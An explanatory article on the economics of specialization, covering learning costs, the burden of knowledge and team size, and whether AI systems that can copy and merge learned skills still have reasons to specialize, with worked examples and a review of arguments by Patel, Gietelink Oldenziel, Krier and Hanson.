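# Copying and merging learned skills, and whether AI systems still have a reason to specialize

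## Why costly learning makes people specialize

In economics, a worker, firm or country specializes by concentrating on a narrow range of activities and relying on trade or teamwork for the rest. Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with the subject, and economists have since offered many reasons why people specialize. One group of reasons starts from the fact that people learn slowly and cannot transfer a skill directly to someone else. When a surgeon retires, her successor has to begin as a student, just as she did. The artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in wide use are computer files that anyone with access can copy. Some writers conclude that AI systems lack the human reason to specialize and may end up as one system that does everything. How far that conclusion holds depends first on how much of human specialization comes from the time and effort that learning takes,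 rather than from something else.

### Skill, tasks and ownership

"Specialization" can mean three things that don't always occur together. *Specialization of skill* means that workers or systems differ in what they can do well. *Division of tasks* means that they do different things at a given time, whether or not their abilities differ. *Separate ownership* means that different people or firms own the businesses or systems that do the work, and each owner makes its own decisions.

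Workers can differ in their skills, their tasks or their employers, and each difference can occur without the other two. During an epidemic, a hospital might have a cardiologist and a dermatologist give the same vaccine all day, so that only their skills differ. Two supermarket assistants with identical training differ only in their tasks when one works at the till and the other stocks shelves, and they can swap at noon. Two bakers who trained at the same school and shape the same kind of loaf differ only in their employers if they work for bakeries with different owners.

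In ordinary working life, skill, tasks and ownership tend to go together. A self-employed plumber has a plumber's skill, does a plumber's work and owns a plumbing business, so it is easy to confuse a claim about one of these with a claim about another. An argument that AI systems will not differ in skill does not settle whether they will divide tasks or who will own them.

### A skill as a fixed cost

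In *Specialization and Human Capital* (1983), the economist Sherwin Rosen treated a skill as an investment with a fixed cost. According to the summary in *Specialization under Uncertainty* (Kovrijnykh and Kovrijnykh, 2004), he argued that the more intensively a person uses a skill, the higher the return on having learned it. The *fixed cost of learning* is the cost of acquiring a skill, which a person incurs once, however much she then uses it. Someone who learns Portuguese, for example, spends the same hours on the grammar whether she then translates for one afternoon or for thirty years.

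Suppose a skill takes $F$ hours to learn and adds $w$ to the value of each hour in which its owner uses it. If she uses it for $h$ hours, each hour of learning returns $wh/F$. This return is proportional to $h$, so if she splits her working life evenly between two such skills, she gets half the return on each that she would get from using it full-time. Two people who are alike in every respect, including talent, therefore still do better by learning different skills and trading.

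Suppose two people each have a career of 40,000 hours (about twenty years of full-time work), and there are two skills that each take 10,000 hours to learn. Customers want both kinds of work in equal amounts. If each person learns a different skill, each has 30,000 hours left to use it, and the pair supplies 60,000 productive hours. If each person learns both skills, each has only 20,000 hours left, and the pair supplies 40,000. The specialists supply 50% more work, although they work no faster than the generalists and an hour of their work is worth no more. The entire difference of 20,000 hours comes from duplicated learning, because each generalist spent 10,000 hours on a skill that the other also had.

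Human learning produces this result only because it has two properties. First, it is slow relative to the length of a career. If each skill took 100 hours to learn instead of 10,000, the specialists would supply 79,800 hours of work and the generalists 79,600. Even a small inconvenience in relying on somebody else would outweigh that gap of a quarter of one percent. Second, each person has to spend her own hours learning. If one of the two could hand her finished skill to the other, they could both become generalists with fewer hours of learning.

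The same calculation applies to employers. *Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor* splits the cost of a worker into a wage and a one-time cost of hiring and training, and notes that a firm earns more on the one-time cost if it reduces turnover, since it loses that investment when a trained worker leaves.

The example favors specialization more than real life does, because it assumes steady demand for both skills and that the thousandth hour of study teaches as much as the first. Kovrijnykh and Kovrijnykh, in a paper written for a class taught by Gary Becker, relax both assumptions. In their model, workers choose what to learn before they know which of two industries will pay better, and they cannot insure themselves against a bad outcome. Some workers always specialize fully, but if productivity swings are large enough, others learn both skills so that they can move to whichever industry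 pays more. Diminishing returns to study also favor learning both skills, because a person who stops studying one subject early to begin another gives up only the least productive hours in the first.

It is harder to say how much this matters in aggregate. *Earning More by Doing Less* (Alon, 2018) models people as getting more out of their study time when they study a narrower set of skills, and finds corresponding changes in the scope of American secondary and post-secondary curricula between 1870 and 2000. In the calibrated model, specialization accounts for roughly 29% of the rise in the skill premium (the extra pay that educated workers earn). This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that the mechanism matters in practice.

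### Smith's three causes and Becker and Murphy's limit

Smith gave a broader list of reasons why dividing up work raises output. In his pin factory example, one worker draws out the wire, another straightens it and a third cuts it. Workers who stay at one task become more dexterous at it, lose no time moving between tasks, and are better placed to invent a machine that speeds it up.

Dexterity depends entirely on learning that is slow and cannot be transferred, because only the person who practises becomes dexterous. Invention depends on such learning in part. A worker sees a possible improvement because of long experience with the job, but once the machine is built, people without that experience can use it. The time lost in moving between tasks does not depend on learning, since even a worker who had mastered every task would lose it.

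Smith also held that the extent of the market is the main limit on the division of labour, because a village has too few customers to keep a narrow specialist busy. Becker and Murphy (1994) dispute this in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*. They begin with workers who are identical by nature and become different by investing in different skills. On their view, most *comparative advantage*, the ability to produce something while giving up less of other goods than another producer would, comes from specialization rather than from inborn differences.

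Their model runs as follows. Making the economy's one good requires a whole range of tasks, and skimping on any of them holds back the output. A team of $n$ people splits the range into equal parts. Each member then divides the time available for each task between getting better at it and doing it. In a larger team each person has fewer tasks, so there is more time to get good at each one. Before any costs of teamwork, output per member is

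$$B = A H^{\gamma} n^{\theta}$$

where $H$ is the general knowledge that workers carry, $\gamma$ measures how strongly that knowledge raises output, $A$ stands for technology, and $\theta$ measures how much an hour of task-specific learning adds to productivity. If $\theta$ is zero, team size drops out of the formula and people gain nothing by splitting up the work. The benefit of dividing labour in this model is therefore a benefit of learning, and specifically of learning that each worker does for herself.

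Against the benefit Becker and Murphy set the cost of coordinating specialists. Members of a large team have more reason to shirk, because each gets a smaller share of the result. Any one of them can hold up the others to extract a better deal. Messages go astray. These costs grow with $n$, and the best team size is the one at which another specialist would add exactly as much to coordination costs as to output. If the cost per member is $\lambda n^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ larger than $\theta$, the best size satisfies

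$$n^{\beta-\theta} = \frac{\theta A H^{\gamma}}{\beta \lambda}$$

With the convenient values $\theta = 1/2$ and $\beta = 3/2$, the left side is $n$. Doubling $H^{\gamma}$, the contribution of knowledge, then doubles the best team size and halves the range of tasks each member covers. Halving the coordination cost $\lambda$ has the same effect.

Most pediatricians do not specialize in single childhood diseases, although they would learn more about a disease if they did. Parents often do not know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several specialists in turn if pediatricians specialized this way. Pediatricians do specialize in liver disease and cancer, where detection and treatment demand a great deal of knowledge. The growth of knowledge is also consistent with the long-term rise in specialization among physicians. Becker and Murphy put the share of specialists at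 probably no more than 15% in the nineteenth century and at over 75% in the United States in recent years.

Becker and Murphy object to Smith's view that market size is what limits specialization, because every large city contains many pediatricians, psychiatrists or copy editors with much the same skills. If market size were the binding limit, these people would have divided their fields further, until none of them had a close competitor. The objection has force, but Becker and Murphy concede that it isn't conclusive, since the specialists may differ in quality or serve separate neighbourhoods, which would be consistent with Smith's view. The dispute matters less than it seems for understanding the role of learning, because slow learning adds to the benefits of specializing, while coordination costs and market size limit specialization however fast people learn.

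### The burden of knowledge

Becker and Murphy assume that packing more knowledge into one person gets harder as knowledge grows. The economist Benjamin Jones looked for the consequences in patent records in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008). He contrasts machines, which can be sold, with human capital (what people know and can do), which "is not transferred easily". Each generation starts with almost no knowledge and takes in information at a limited rate, so as the stock of knowledge grows, newcomers have more to learn before they reach its frontier. They can study longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower field, which makes them dependent on colleagues. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip design, so they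 needed Federico Faggin.

The data cover the 2.9 million utility patents that the United States granted between 1963 and 1999, with inventors' names for the 2.1 million granted from 1975 onward. The average number of inventors per patent rose 35%, from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, and it rose in all 36 technological categories that Jones examined. The age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Jones measured specialization by how often inventors who patented alone changed fields between patents, since a team's change of field may only reflect a change of colleagues. These solo inventors switched fields less often over time, which he interprets as a 6% increase in specialization per decade.

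He also compared fields at a given time. He measured how much knowledge lies beneath a patent by counting the earlier patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Where this count is higher, inventors work in larger teams and switch fields less. The age at first invention hardly varies, though one might expect people in difficult fields to study longer. It is about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories.

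Jones's model accounts for this by letting people choose their field. Learning a fraction $b$ of a field of depth $D$ costs an innovator $(bD)^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ sets how quickly the cost rises as she learns more. Fields that are hard to enter attract fewer people, and the weaker competition raises incomes there until careers in every field pay equally well. People in all fields then choose the same amount of education, $bD$, so innovators in a field twice as deep learn half as large a fraction of it. Turning an idea into a working invention takes all of the field's knowledge, so if each person knows a quarter of it, the team has four members.

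The evidence has weaknesses. Jones could find birth dates for only 7.5% of the American inventors, and these were not a random sample, because he could find dates only for people who had at some point patented without already having assigned the rights to an employer. Field-switching is an indirect measure of how narrow a person's knowledge is. Jones grants that each trend alone has other possible explanations, but the trends together are stronger evidence. If the frontier of knowledge had not moved, people who studied longer should have become broader, but the patent records show inventors starting later and working more narrowly.

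The burden of knowledge depends on the two properties in the career example more than any other cause in this literature does. In Jones's model, people give up breadth because learning takes too many hours, not because narrowness has value of its own. Broad innovators have more ideas in the model, and Jones suggests that they may also judge better which ideas are worth pursuing and need fewer teammates to carry them out. He adds that a faster way of passing knowledge to the young could in principle outpace the growth of knowledge, but he expects physiology to limit how fast it can be passed on.

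People may also choose breadth even when everyone would earn more by specializing. *The Knowledge Trap* (Jones, 2008), a separate paper on why some countries stay poor, gives three reasons. There may be no expert to learn from, as when someone wants to learn heart surgery where there are no heart surgeons. There may be too few people with the matching skill, since a heart surgeon is of little use where nobody can give an anesthetic. Or working together may cost too much.

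The middle reason can keep people generalists even when they would all produce more as specialists. Suppose a job has two parts. A generalist has skill 1 at both and produces 1/2 working alone. A specialist has skill $m$ at one part and none at the other, and any pair keeps only a fraction $c$ of its output after coordination losses. If $m$ is 4 and $c$ is 0.4, two matching specialists produce 1.6 together, or 0.8 each, compared with the generalist's 0.5. But the first person to specialize can only pair with a generalist, and together they produce 0.8. The generalist will not join for less than the 0.5 available from working alone, which leaves the specialist 0.3. She would have done better as a generalist, so no one has a reason to specialize first. This trap exists whenever $c$ lies between $1/m$ and $1/\sqrt{m}$. It assumes that people commit years to training before they meet the firms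 that might have coordinated them, which is roughly true of doctors and engineers. Someone who could retrain in a week would risk little by specializing first.

### The parts of an AI system

Chatbots and most other current AI systems are *neural networks*, which are very large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The *weights* are the numbers inside the function, often many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, and they hold what the network has learned. Training a language model begins with arbitrary weights. A program gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next *token* (a word or a piece of a word), measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The resulting skills, such as translating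 Portuguese and adding fractions, are spread over the same weights rather than written down as rules.

A *checkpoint* is a saved set of a model's weights from which further training can start. It is an ordinary file. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto a computer and runs it. Each running copy is an *instance*, and a company can run thousands of instances of one checkpoint at once.

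Those instances share their weights but not their *context*, which is the text and other input an instance works from, including its instructions, the documents it has received, and the conversation so far. One instance might be reviewing a lease while another plans a delivery route. The details of the lease are in the first instance's context, not in the weights, so they are lost when the job ends unless somebody saves them. Like the supermarket assistants, the two instances have different tasks but the same abilities.

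*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a narrower body of data or tasks, and it changes the weights. A hospital might train a checkpoint on radiology reports, while a law firm trains the same checkpoint on contracts. Each ends up with a new checkpoint that is usually better at the material it was trained on and sometimes worse at other things. Researchers call a model fine-tuned for one domain a *specialist*, and a single model meant to perform well in many domains a *generalist*.

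## The argument that AI systems lose this reason

In the career example, two people who each learned both skills spent 20,000 more hours on learning than two specialists did. Suppose that each had instead learned one skill and then copied it into the other's head in a minute. Both would have had two skills and 30,000 hours left in which to use them, so the specialists would have had no advantage. Several writers think that AI systems are in this position, or soon will be, because a file holds whatever a model has learned. Their argument has five premises:

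1. People specialize because learning is costly and they cannot transfer a skill to someone else.
2. Copying a skill that an AI system has learned costs next to nothing.
3. One system can combine skills that separate systems have learned, with little loss.
4. Whoever wants to combine those skills is free to do so.
5. No other cause of specialization is strong enough to make AI systems specialize.

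Therefore AI systems will not specialize.

Published versions of the argument tend to spell out the first three premises and say less about the other two. They also tend to treat copying and combining as one step. A company that copies a hospital's radiology checkpoint and a law firm's contracts checkpoint has two models, each strong in one field. Running more instances of them doesn't produce one that is good at both jobs, so AI systems could remain narrow specialists even if copying were free. To get a single model that reads scans and contracts equally well, someone has to combine the two skills, with permission from the hospital and the law firm.

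The premise about people is meant to make the last premise plausible, not to establish what AI systems can do. If people specialized only because they learn slowly and cannot transfer what they learn, an AI system without that handicap would have none of the human reasons to specialize, and a defender of the argument would only have to rule out reasons peculiar to AI. If people have other reasons too, such as the time lost in moving between tasks, which is on Smith's list, the defender also has to answer each of those.

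### Earlier versions

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. They disagreed partly about whether AI systems would trade what they had learned. Yudkowsky argued in *Permitted Possibilities, & Locality* (2008) that differences in design would make this hard. He wrote that even two AIs of the same design would each form their own concept of an apple on first seeing one, and that whatever they then learned about apples would be in different internal languages. Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* (2008) that AI would need an enormous stock of content, and that groups who share improvements through common standards usually beat loners who start from scratch.

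Yudkowsky expected that one system might pull ahead of everyone, but he doubted that learned content would move easily between systems. Hanson thought it would, which gave him a reason to expect many parties to improve together. So easy sharing does not by itself favor a single system. If rivals can copy from the leader, it may help them keep competing.

Kaj Sotala's survey *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) listed copyability and the transfer of skills as separate advantages of minds that run on computers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion copies of one program that periodically synchronize their databases, so that every copy knows what any copy learned in the previous hour. He added that this would require a standard format for what the copies store and would not work between just any two machine minds.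 His claim therefore covers copies of one program and leaves open whether programs from different developers could do the same.

Bostrom also doubted that AI systems would stay specialized for another reason. The engineer Eric Drexler had outlined a way to keep them specialized, but according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Bostrom and the essayist Gwern Branwen worried that the incentive to add more general abilities would be too strong, because an AI is more helpful the more tasks people hand over to it. This reasoning doesn't depend on copying, since a general system could be worth building even if its developer had to train every skill into it from scratch.

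### Patel's merging firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the idea to companies. He imagines a firm in which every worker and manager is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do basically anything a person can. His example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, works from filtered reports and meetings and cannot absorb what hundreds of teams know. Patel replaces him with a central AI called "mega-Sundar", which sends out copies of itself to do the firm's work and takes back what they learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision.

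Patel compares this to Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers, but he expects merging to become more efficient than averaging changes to the weights. The copies might send back written summaries or share the patterns of numbers they compute internally, or the firm might edit particular weights to add a specific insight. Patel expects every copy to be able to pass on what it knows almost perfectly.

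He contrasts this with the years people spend teaching each other what a job requires. He suggests, much as Jones did, that this may be why top achievers in many fields are getting older. He also borrows the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's idea that a society's rate of innovation depends on how many minds it contains and how freely information moves among them. A firm with millions of AGIs that share everything would do well on both counts.

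Patel says at the start of the essay that he is 25% sure it "roughly describes how firms of AGIs will actually work". That figure covers the whole essay rather than merging in particular, and he calls the exercise "shooting-the-shit", so the essay is better read as a scenario than as a forecast. The scenario also makes the argument easier because the firm owns all of its copies, so no outsider can stop it from combining what they have learned. Patel still expects the central AI's copies to be highly specialized, so he does not conclude that specialization would disappear.

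### The post on LessWrong

The fullest statement of the argument is *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, a May 2026 post by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning. The post lists five constraints that make economics a useful way to study people. People cannot share their internal states. They learn slowly and with effort. Knowledge loses something when it passes from one person to another. People have to negotiate to coordinate. And capabilities are "rivalrous", meaning that a person using her brain for law cannot use it for medicine at the same time. Gietelink Oldenziel argues that none of these constraints may matter for AGI.

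Slow learning and lossy transfer are the reasons for specialization in premise 1. The cost of negotiation is not a reason to specialize, since lower coordination costs lead to more specialization in Becker and Murphy's model. Gietelink Oldenziel also claims that AI systems would have no use for contracts or prices. Removing the need to negotiate might explain that, but it doesn't explain why they would stop specializing.

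His central claim is that when one AI masters protein folding or contract law, it will "simply share the relevant weights, like copying a file", and the receiving AI will gain years of experience in milliseconds. But an AI that replaced its own weights with the file would gain the new skill and lose whatever it alone had known. To be better off, the receiving AI has to keep its old skills and add the new one, so the claim depends on skills being easy to combine as well as to copy.

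Gietelink Oldenziel supports the idea of combining with a result from theory. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that weighs every explanation a computer could express, and AIXI extends it to choosing actions. He takes from these models the idea that one can amalgamate many minds into one that is almost as good at any task as each of its members. For prediction, a short calculation shows why. Let $P_i(x)$ be the probability that predictor $i$ gives to a sequence of events $x$, and let a mixture average the predictors with weights $w_i$ that add up to one:

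$$M(x) = \sum_i w_i P_i(x)$$

The sum is at least as large as any single term in it, so $M(x) \geq w_i P_i(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 M(x) \leq -\log_2 P_i(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

The left side is the mixture's total penalty for bad predictions, in bits. With 1,000 predictors of equal weight, the mixture does at most about 10 bits worse than the best of them, however long the sequence is. The mixture runs all 1,000 predictors and weighs their answers, so it needs at least as much computation as all of them together. Solomonoff induction does the same with infinitely many predictors, which no computer can do. The theory therefore shows that one system could match many specialists with unlimited computing power, but not that someone can combine the specialists into a network no bigger than one of them. Gietelink Oldenziel calls the models highly idealized, but he thinks current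 AI already resembles them.

As evidence from current AI, he writes that frontier models (the most capable models available at a given time) from OpenAI, DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic do best at virtually all tasks that AI can do well, with minor exceptions such as the board game Go. He says that every few months somebody announces a specialized system that beats them at medical diagnosis or legal reasoning, and a few months later a new general model overtakes it. He regards this as an instance of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human expertise. The post gives no measurements of how often this happens or how large the exceptions are.

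Even if the observation is correct, it is weak evidence that separately learned skills combine easily. Gietelink Oldenziel attributes frontier models' lead to developers training them on the whole internet and adding other people's innovations through fine-tuning, context or more computing power. A model improved this way learns the skill again, perhaps at low cost, rather than receiving it from the specialist's weights. A developer could therefore build a system that does everything either by combining the skills of existing specialists or by training a single model on everything from the start. Training a single model doesn't depend on premise 3, but the developer has to pay for the training and get the data.

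Gietelink Oldenziel concludes that people collaborate to work around the limits of their brains. They cannot fit all knowledge into one head, live long enough to master everything or share what their brains have learned. He expects a universal AGI to have no more need to trade with itself than the two halves of a brain have to trade with each other. He thinks economists should be asking why AGIs would stay separate enough to need trade, instead of how they will trade.

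Readers objected in the comments that every job requires its own context, so giving an AI a job already specializes it. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that any worker has to know which job to do, and may also need experience that matters only for that job. He thinks one machine could hold the experience for many jobs and switch among them. He expects the workplace-specific part to be small, since people become competent in most jobs within six months to three years, and some of that time goes into general professional skills that the AI would already have. One commenter accepted that a single kind of model might learn any job quickly but doubted that one model would ever know all jobs at once, because new contexts would keep appearing at least as fast as models could absorb them.

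### Krier's view

The post is a reply to remarks by Séb Krier, who leads a policy development team at Google DeepMind and called them "half-baked thoughts". The economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted them in full as *Séb Krier* (2025). Krier thinks it is probably wrong to expect one model to do all the work, because context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) are limited and running a model costs money. He writes that most innovations come from cooperation and competition rather than from a single genius. He expects further gains from organizing models better, and he thinks most of the value of AI will come from products that adapt models to particular users' needs.

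Gietelink Oldenziel quotes the remark about genius but leaves out the next sentence, in which Krier grants that individual intelligence also matters and that smarter agents are better. He also speculates that Krier may not believe AGI is possible, or may think it very distant. But in his longer essay, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier expects AI agents to be superintelligent both individually and collectively. He doesn't think it follows that a single AGI will do all economically valuable tasks. He argues that running a very general model for every specialized task is expensive, so developers will compress general models and distill them by training smaller models to reproduce their outputs. Many of the resulting agents may derive from the same few models and still be specialized.

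Krier and four colleagues develop the point in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They propose that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. To produce a financial report, one agent might search for news and company filings, a second extract the revenue figures and a third write code to analyze trends, while a fourth assigns the work and assembles the result. They also argue that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often pick a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, they add, a specialized model might still cost slightly less. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) also suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together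 than any one model.

The two sides are partly discussing different systems. The patchwork consists of agents that lack one another's skills, while Gietelink Oldenziel starts from an AGI that can learn any skill. He answers Krier's remark about products in the same way, since an AGI could also learn to design good products. But the two sides would still disagree about cost even if they had the same AGI in mind. Krier's main objection is to premise 5. He could accept that developers can copy and combine skills freely and still expect specialized systems, because a model that holds every skill may cost more to run than a given job is worth.

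### Three conclusions

"AI systems will not specialize" can mean at least three things, and they need different premises.

| Conclusion | What it rules out | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Each instance can do every job | Differences in skill among one developer's instances | 2, and also 3 if separate models or instances learned the skills |
| One developer's model holds every skill | Skills that only other organizations' models have | 2, 3 and 4, and the part of 5 that concerns keeping skills in separate models |
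| One system does all the work in the economy | Any work by other systems, and trade among their owners | 2, 3, 4 and all of 5, which 1 is meant to support |

The claim that each instance can do every job applies within one developer's systems, and "every job" means any job that at least one of those systems has learned. If the developer has trained one model on everything, copying alone makes the claim true. If it has trained a radiology model and a contracts model, it must first combine them, which it can do without anyone's permission because it owns both. The claim is only about what the instances are able to do, so it doesn't depend on a theory of why people specialize, and the instances may still do different work.

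For one developer's model to hold every skill, it must include those that other organizations' models learned first. The developer needs access to the weights of the hospital's model, or to enough of the hospital's data for its own model to learn the skill. The developer must also consider one large model worth having, which depends partly on the running costs Krier discusses. Several developers could each have such a model. The pattern Gietelink Oldenziel describes is closest to this outcome, since he names four companies whose models all lead at nearly everything.

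This conclusion is stronger than the first only if the developer runs full copies of its model. In Patel's firm, the central AI would absorb every skill the firm has, but its specialized copies could not each do every job.

If "specialize" refers only to skill, the five premises do not show that one system will do all the work. Two companies could own AI systems with identical skills and stay separate, just as the two bakers with the same training worked for different owners. The conclusion follows only if premise 5 rules out every reason for separate ownership as well as every reason for differences in skill. Even then, the single system would have to do many jobs at once, so its instances would still divide tasks among themselves.

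Some writers also expect fewer owners because AI could let firms grow larger. The economist Ronald Coase explained companies as a way to avoid transaction costs, such as the cost of finding and hiring workers again every morning. On this theory, firms grow when it becomes cheaper to coordinate work inside them, and AI copies might coordinate at very low cost. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) study how AI could change the economy as it gets better at individual skills and at working with other AI agents. In Imas's summary, sufficiently capable AI can let firms grow past the limit that Coase's theory puts on their size. Patel also expects much larger firms, but he doesn't think that one firm must take over the economy. He argues that a firm's internal plans need an outside measure of success, and that a company that grows too large may be guided less by the profits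 and losses that markets provide.

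## What copying changes and what it leaves unchanged

Premise 2, that copying a learned skill costs almost nothing, is the least likely of the five to be wrong. Even a model with a trillion weights fits on an ordinary hard drive. But each additional running copy needs more computing power. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel concludes that computing power, rather than the difficulty of finding or training talent, will limit how many experts a firm can have.

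A copy has the same skills as the original and no others. The economist Robin Hanson told Gizmodo that someone could train one emulated person to be a good lawyer and then copy that person to make a billion good lawyers. The copies would not know how to set a broken arm unless the original did.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson works out what would happen if engineers could scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. He calls such a model an *em*, short for emulation. Ems are a useful test of premise 2 because he assumes that people can copy them but not combine them. In a talk on the book, he describes an em as a black box that its operator can turn on or off, copy, erase, speed up or slow down. Nobody knows how to edit one, so an operator can't extract musical skill from one em and add it to another.

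Copying on these terms ends the shortage of experts. Hanson argued this in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which imagines an emulated contract lawyer willing to copy herself as long as each copy can earn a living. Even a few such lawyers would drive the wages of all contract lawyers down to about the lowest any of them would accept. There would be more contract lawyers, and a large share of them would be copies of one person. If a trade paid enough to cover the cost of learning it, and no emulated worker yet knew it, somebody would make a copy to learn it. Every trade would then have plenty of workers, though each worker might know only one trade.

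### The career example with 1,000 copies

In the earlier example, each skill took 10,000 hours to learn, a career lasted 40,000 hours, and customers wanted both kinds of work in equal amounts. Now suppose there are 1,000 workers instead of two. People would each have to spend part of their own 40,000 hours learning, but copies of a trained model are made after the learning is done, so each can work for the full 40,000 hours. An hour of learning here means the amount of training that costs as much as an hour of one copy's work.

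| Workforce | Total hours of learning | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with one skill each | 10 million | 30 million |
| 1,000 people with both skills | 20 million | 20 million |
| 500 copies of each of two one-skill models | 20,000 | 40 million |
| 1,000 copies of one model with both skills | 20,000 | 40 million |

Among people, specialists still supply 50% more work than generalists, but among copies they supply the same amount. Teaching both skills to one model takes a developer 20,000 hours, the same as teaching one skill to each of two models, because in both cases the developer teaches each skill only once.

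Specialization therefore no longer reduces the amount of learning required, and neither does generality, so a developer considering only that amount has no reason to prefer either arrangement. This is not enough to support the argument about AI. It shows that AI systems lack one human reason to specialize, but not that they have a reason to be general.

The result depends on each skill being learned only once. If two rival companies each train their own model in both skills, they train for a total of 40,000 hours instead of 20,000. But the extra 20,000 hours is 0.05% of the work that 1,000 copies do, so avoiding the duplication would be a weak reason for either company to specialize.

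### Smaller costs that decide the choice

Training is now such a small part of the total that small differences in productivity can easily outweigh it. If generalist copies were 1% less productive than specialists, the developer would lose 400,000 hours of work, 20 times the hours spent on training. If they were 1% more productive, the developer would gain the same amount.

Keeping a checkpoint for each skill on disk protects the operator of an AI system against uneven demand about as well as a generalist would. Suppose one skill is reviewing contracts and the other is reading scans, and 700 contracts and 300 scans arrive at once. With 500 specialists of each kind, 200 contracts have to wait while 200 scan readers sit idle. Among people this could be a serious loss, and it is why some workers in Kovrijnykh and Kovrijnykh's model learn both skills. The operator of an AI system can shut down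 the 200 idle instances and load the contracts checkpoint onto the same computers.

Switching checkpoints helps less when a single job needs both skills. A malpractice claim, for example, may depend on what a scan shows and on what an insurance policy covers. Two specialists would have to pass the case back and forth, and one might leave out a detail the other needed. A generalist avoids these handoffs, so the mix of skills within each job matters more than swings in demand between jobs.

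Generalists also gain if learning one skill helps with the other. If a model that can already read contracts needs only 8,000 hours to learn to read scans, the developer saves 2,000 hours of training, equal to 0.005% of the work that the copies will do. Transfer between skills matters much more if it makes the copies better at their work. A developer can get part of the benefit without a generalist by training one model in what the two skills have in common, copying it, and training each copy in a different specialty.

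However, merging two specialists into a generalist may lose some of their skill. The generalist may also cost more to run than a model with only one of the skills. And if one model can learn only so fast, two models that train at the same time will be ready sooner than one that learns both skills in turn. Even small drawbacks can be enough to favor specialization. If the merged model were 1% less productive and nothing else differed, the developer would do better to keep the specialists separate.

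### Why more copies make narrow skills worth learning

Copying also changes which skills are worth learning at all. Suppose that a skill costs $F$ to learn and that each copy gains $b$ from it over its working life. With $N$ copies, the skill is worth learning when

$$N b > F$$

This extends Rosen's point that a skill pays more the more intensively its owner uses it. A person can use a skill only for the hours she has, but a developer who trains one model benefits from every hour that any copy works.

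Suppose that contracts for salvaging sunken ships make up 1% of a legal model's work, and that 10,000 hours of special training would raise its output on them by 10%. Over 40,000 hours of work, one copy spends 400 hours on salvage contracts, so it gains the equivalent of 40 hours from the training. A human lawyer with the same mix of work would have no good reason to train for 10,000 hours to gain that much. But the model needs to be trained only once, however many copies are made. With 250 copies, the total gain equals the time spent on training, and with 1,000 it is 40,000 hours, four times the training time. With a million copies, the training would make up for its 10,000 hours by saving each copy 36 seconds over its entire working life.

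More copies also justify deeper training in a given skill. Suppose that every doubling of the training time adds the same amount to what a copy can do, so that $T$ hours of training are worth $a \ln T$ hours to each copy. The developer's net gain is

$$N a \ln T - T$$

which is largest when $T = aN$. If $a$ is 40, a single worker should stop after 40 hours of training. A developer with 1,000 copies should continue for 40,000 hours, as long as an entire career in the example. Returns to training might diminish faster than this formula assumes, in which case the best amount of training would grow more slowly with the number of copies.

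A narrow skill can be worth buying without needing a separate model. In the salvage example, the 1,000 copies spend a total of 400,000 hours on salvage contracts. Ten full-time specialists could do the same work. Each would gain 4,000 hours from the training, so the total gain would still be 40,000 hours, and the developer would still pay for the training once. The developer can use the condition $Nb > F$ to decide which skills to buy, but can still put them all in one model or divide them among several.

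The number of worthwhile skills does affect that choice, however. Suppose each extra skill made a generalist 0.001% more expensive to run. Two skills would add almost nothing to the cost, but 10,000 would add about 10%. When copying makes thousands of narrow skills worth learning, the small cost of holding each one can add up to a reason to specialize.

The condition also changes how market size limits specialization. Unlike the specialist in Smith's village, a copied specialist doesn't have to stay busy in any one place, because its operator can start an instance when a job arrives and shut it down afterwards. The limit is the total demand for the skill everywhere the developer can sell it. If the whole world needed only 1,000 hours of work on salvage contracts, training that improved that work by 10% would be worth 100 hours, however many copies the developer made.

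### Hanson's copied workers

Hanson applies the first part of this reasoning to ems. If employers train one em and copy it many times, training costs less per worker. He expects em firms to have more specific job roles than today's firms. Cheaper training may be one reason, but he also expects em firms to be larger and better managed, and to put more effort into coordination. As in Becker and Murphy's model, better coordination could narrow roles even if training costs stayed the same.

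Hanson adds that employers would want workers whose productivity varies little but trainees whose productivity varies a lot. Variation among trainees is useful because an employer can train several candidates and copy only the best, which is another reason copying justifies more training in a single skill. In the 1,000-copy example, training 20 candidates instead of one in a single skill would take an extra 190,000 hours. If that skill accounts for half of the work, the extra training is worthwhile as long as the best candidate is at least 1% more productive than a typical one.

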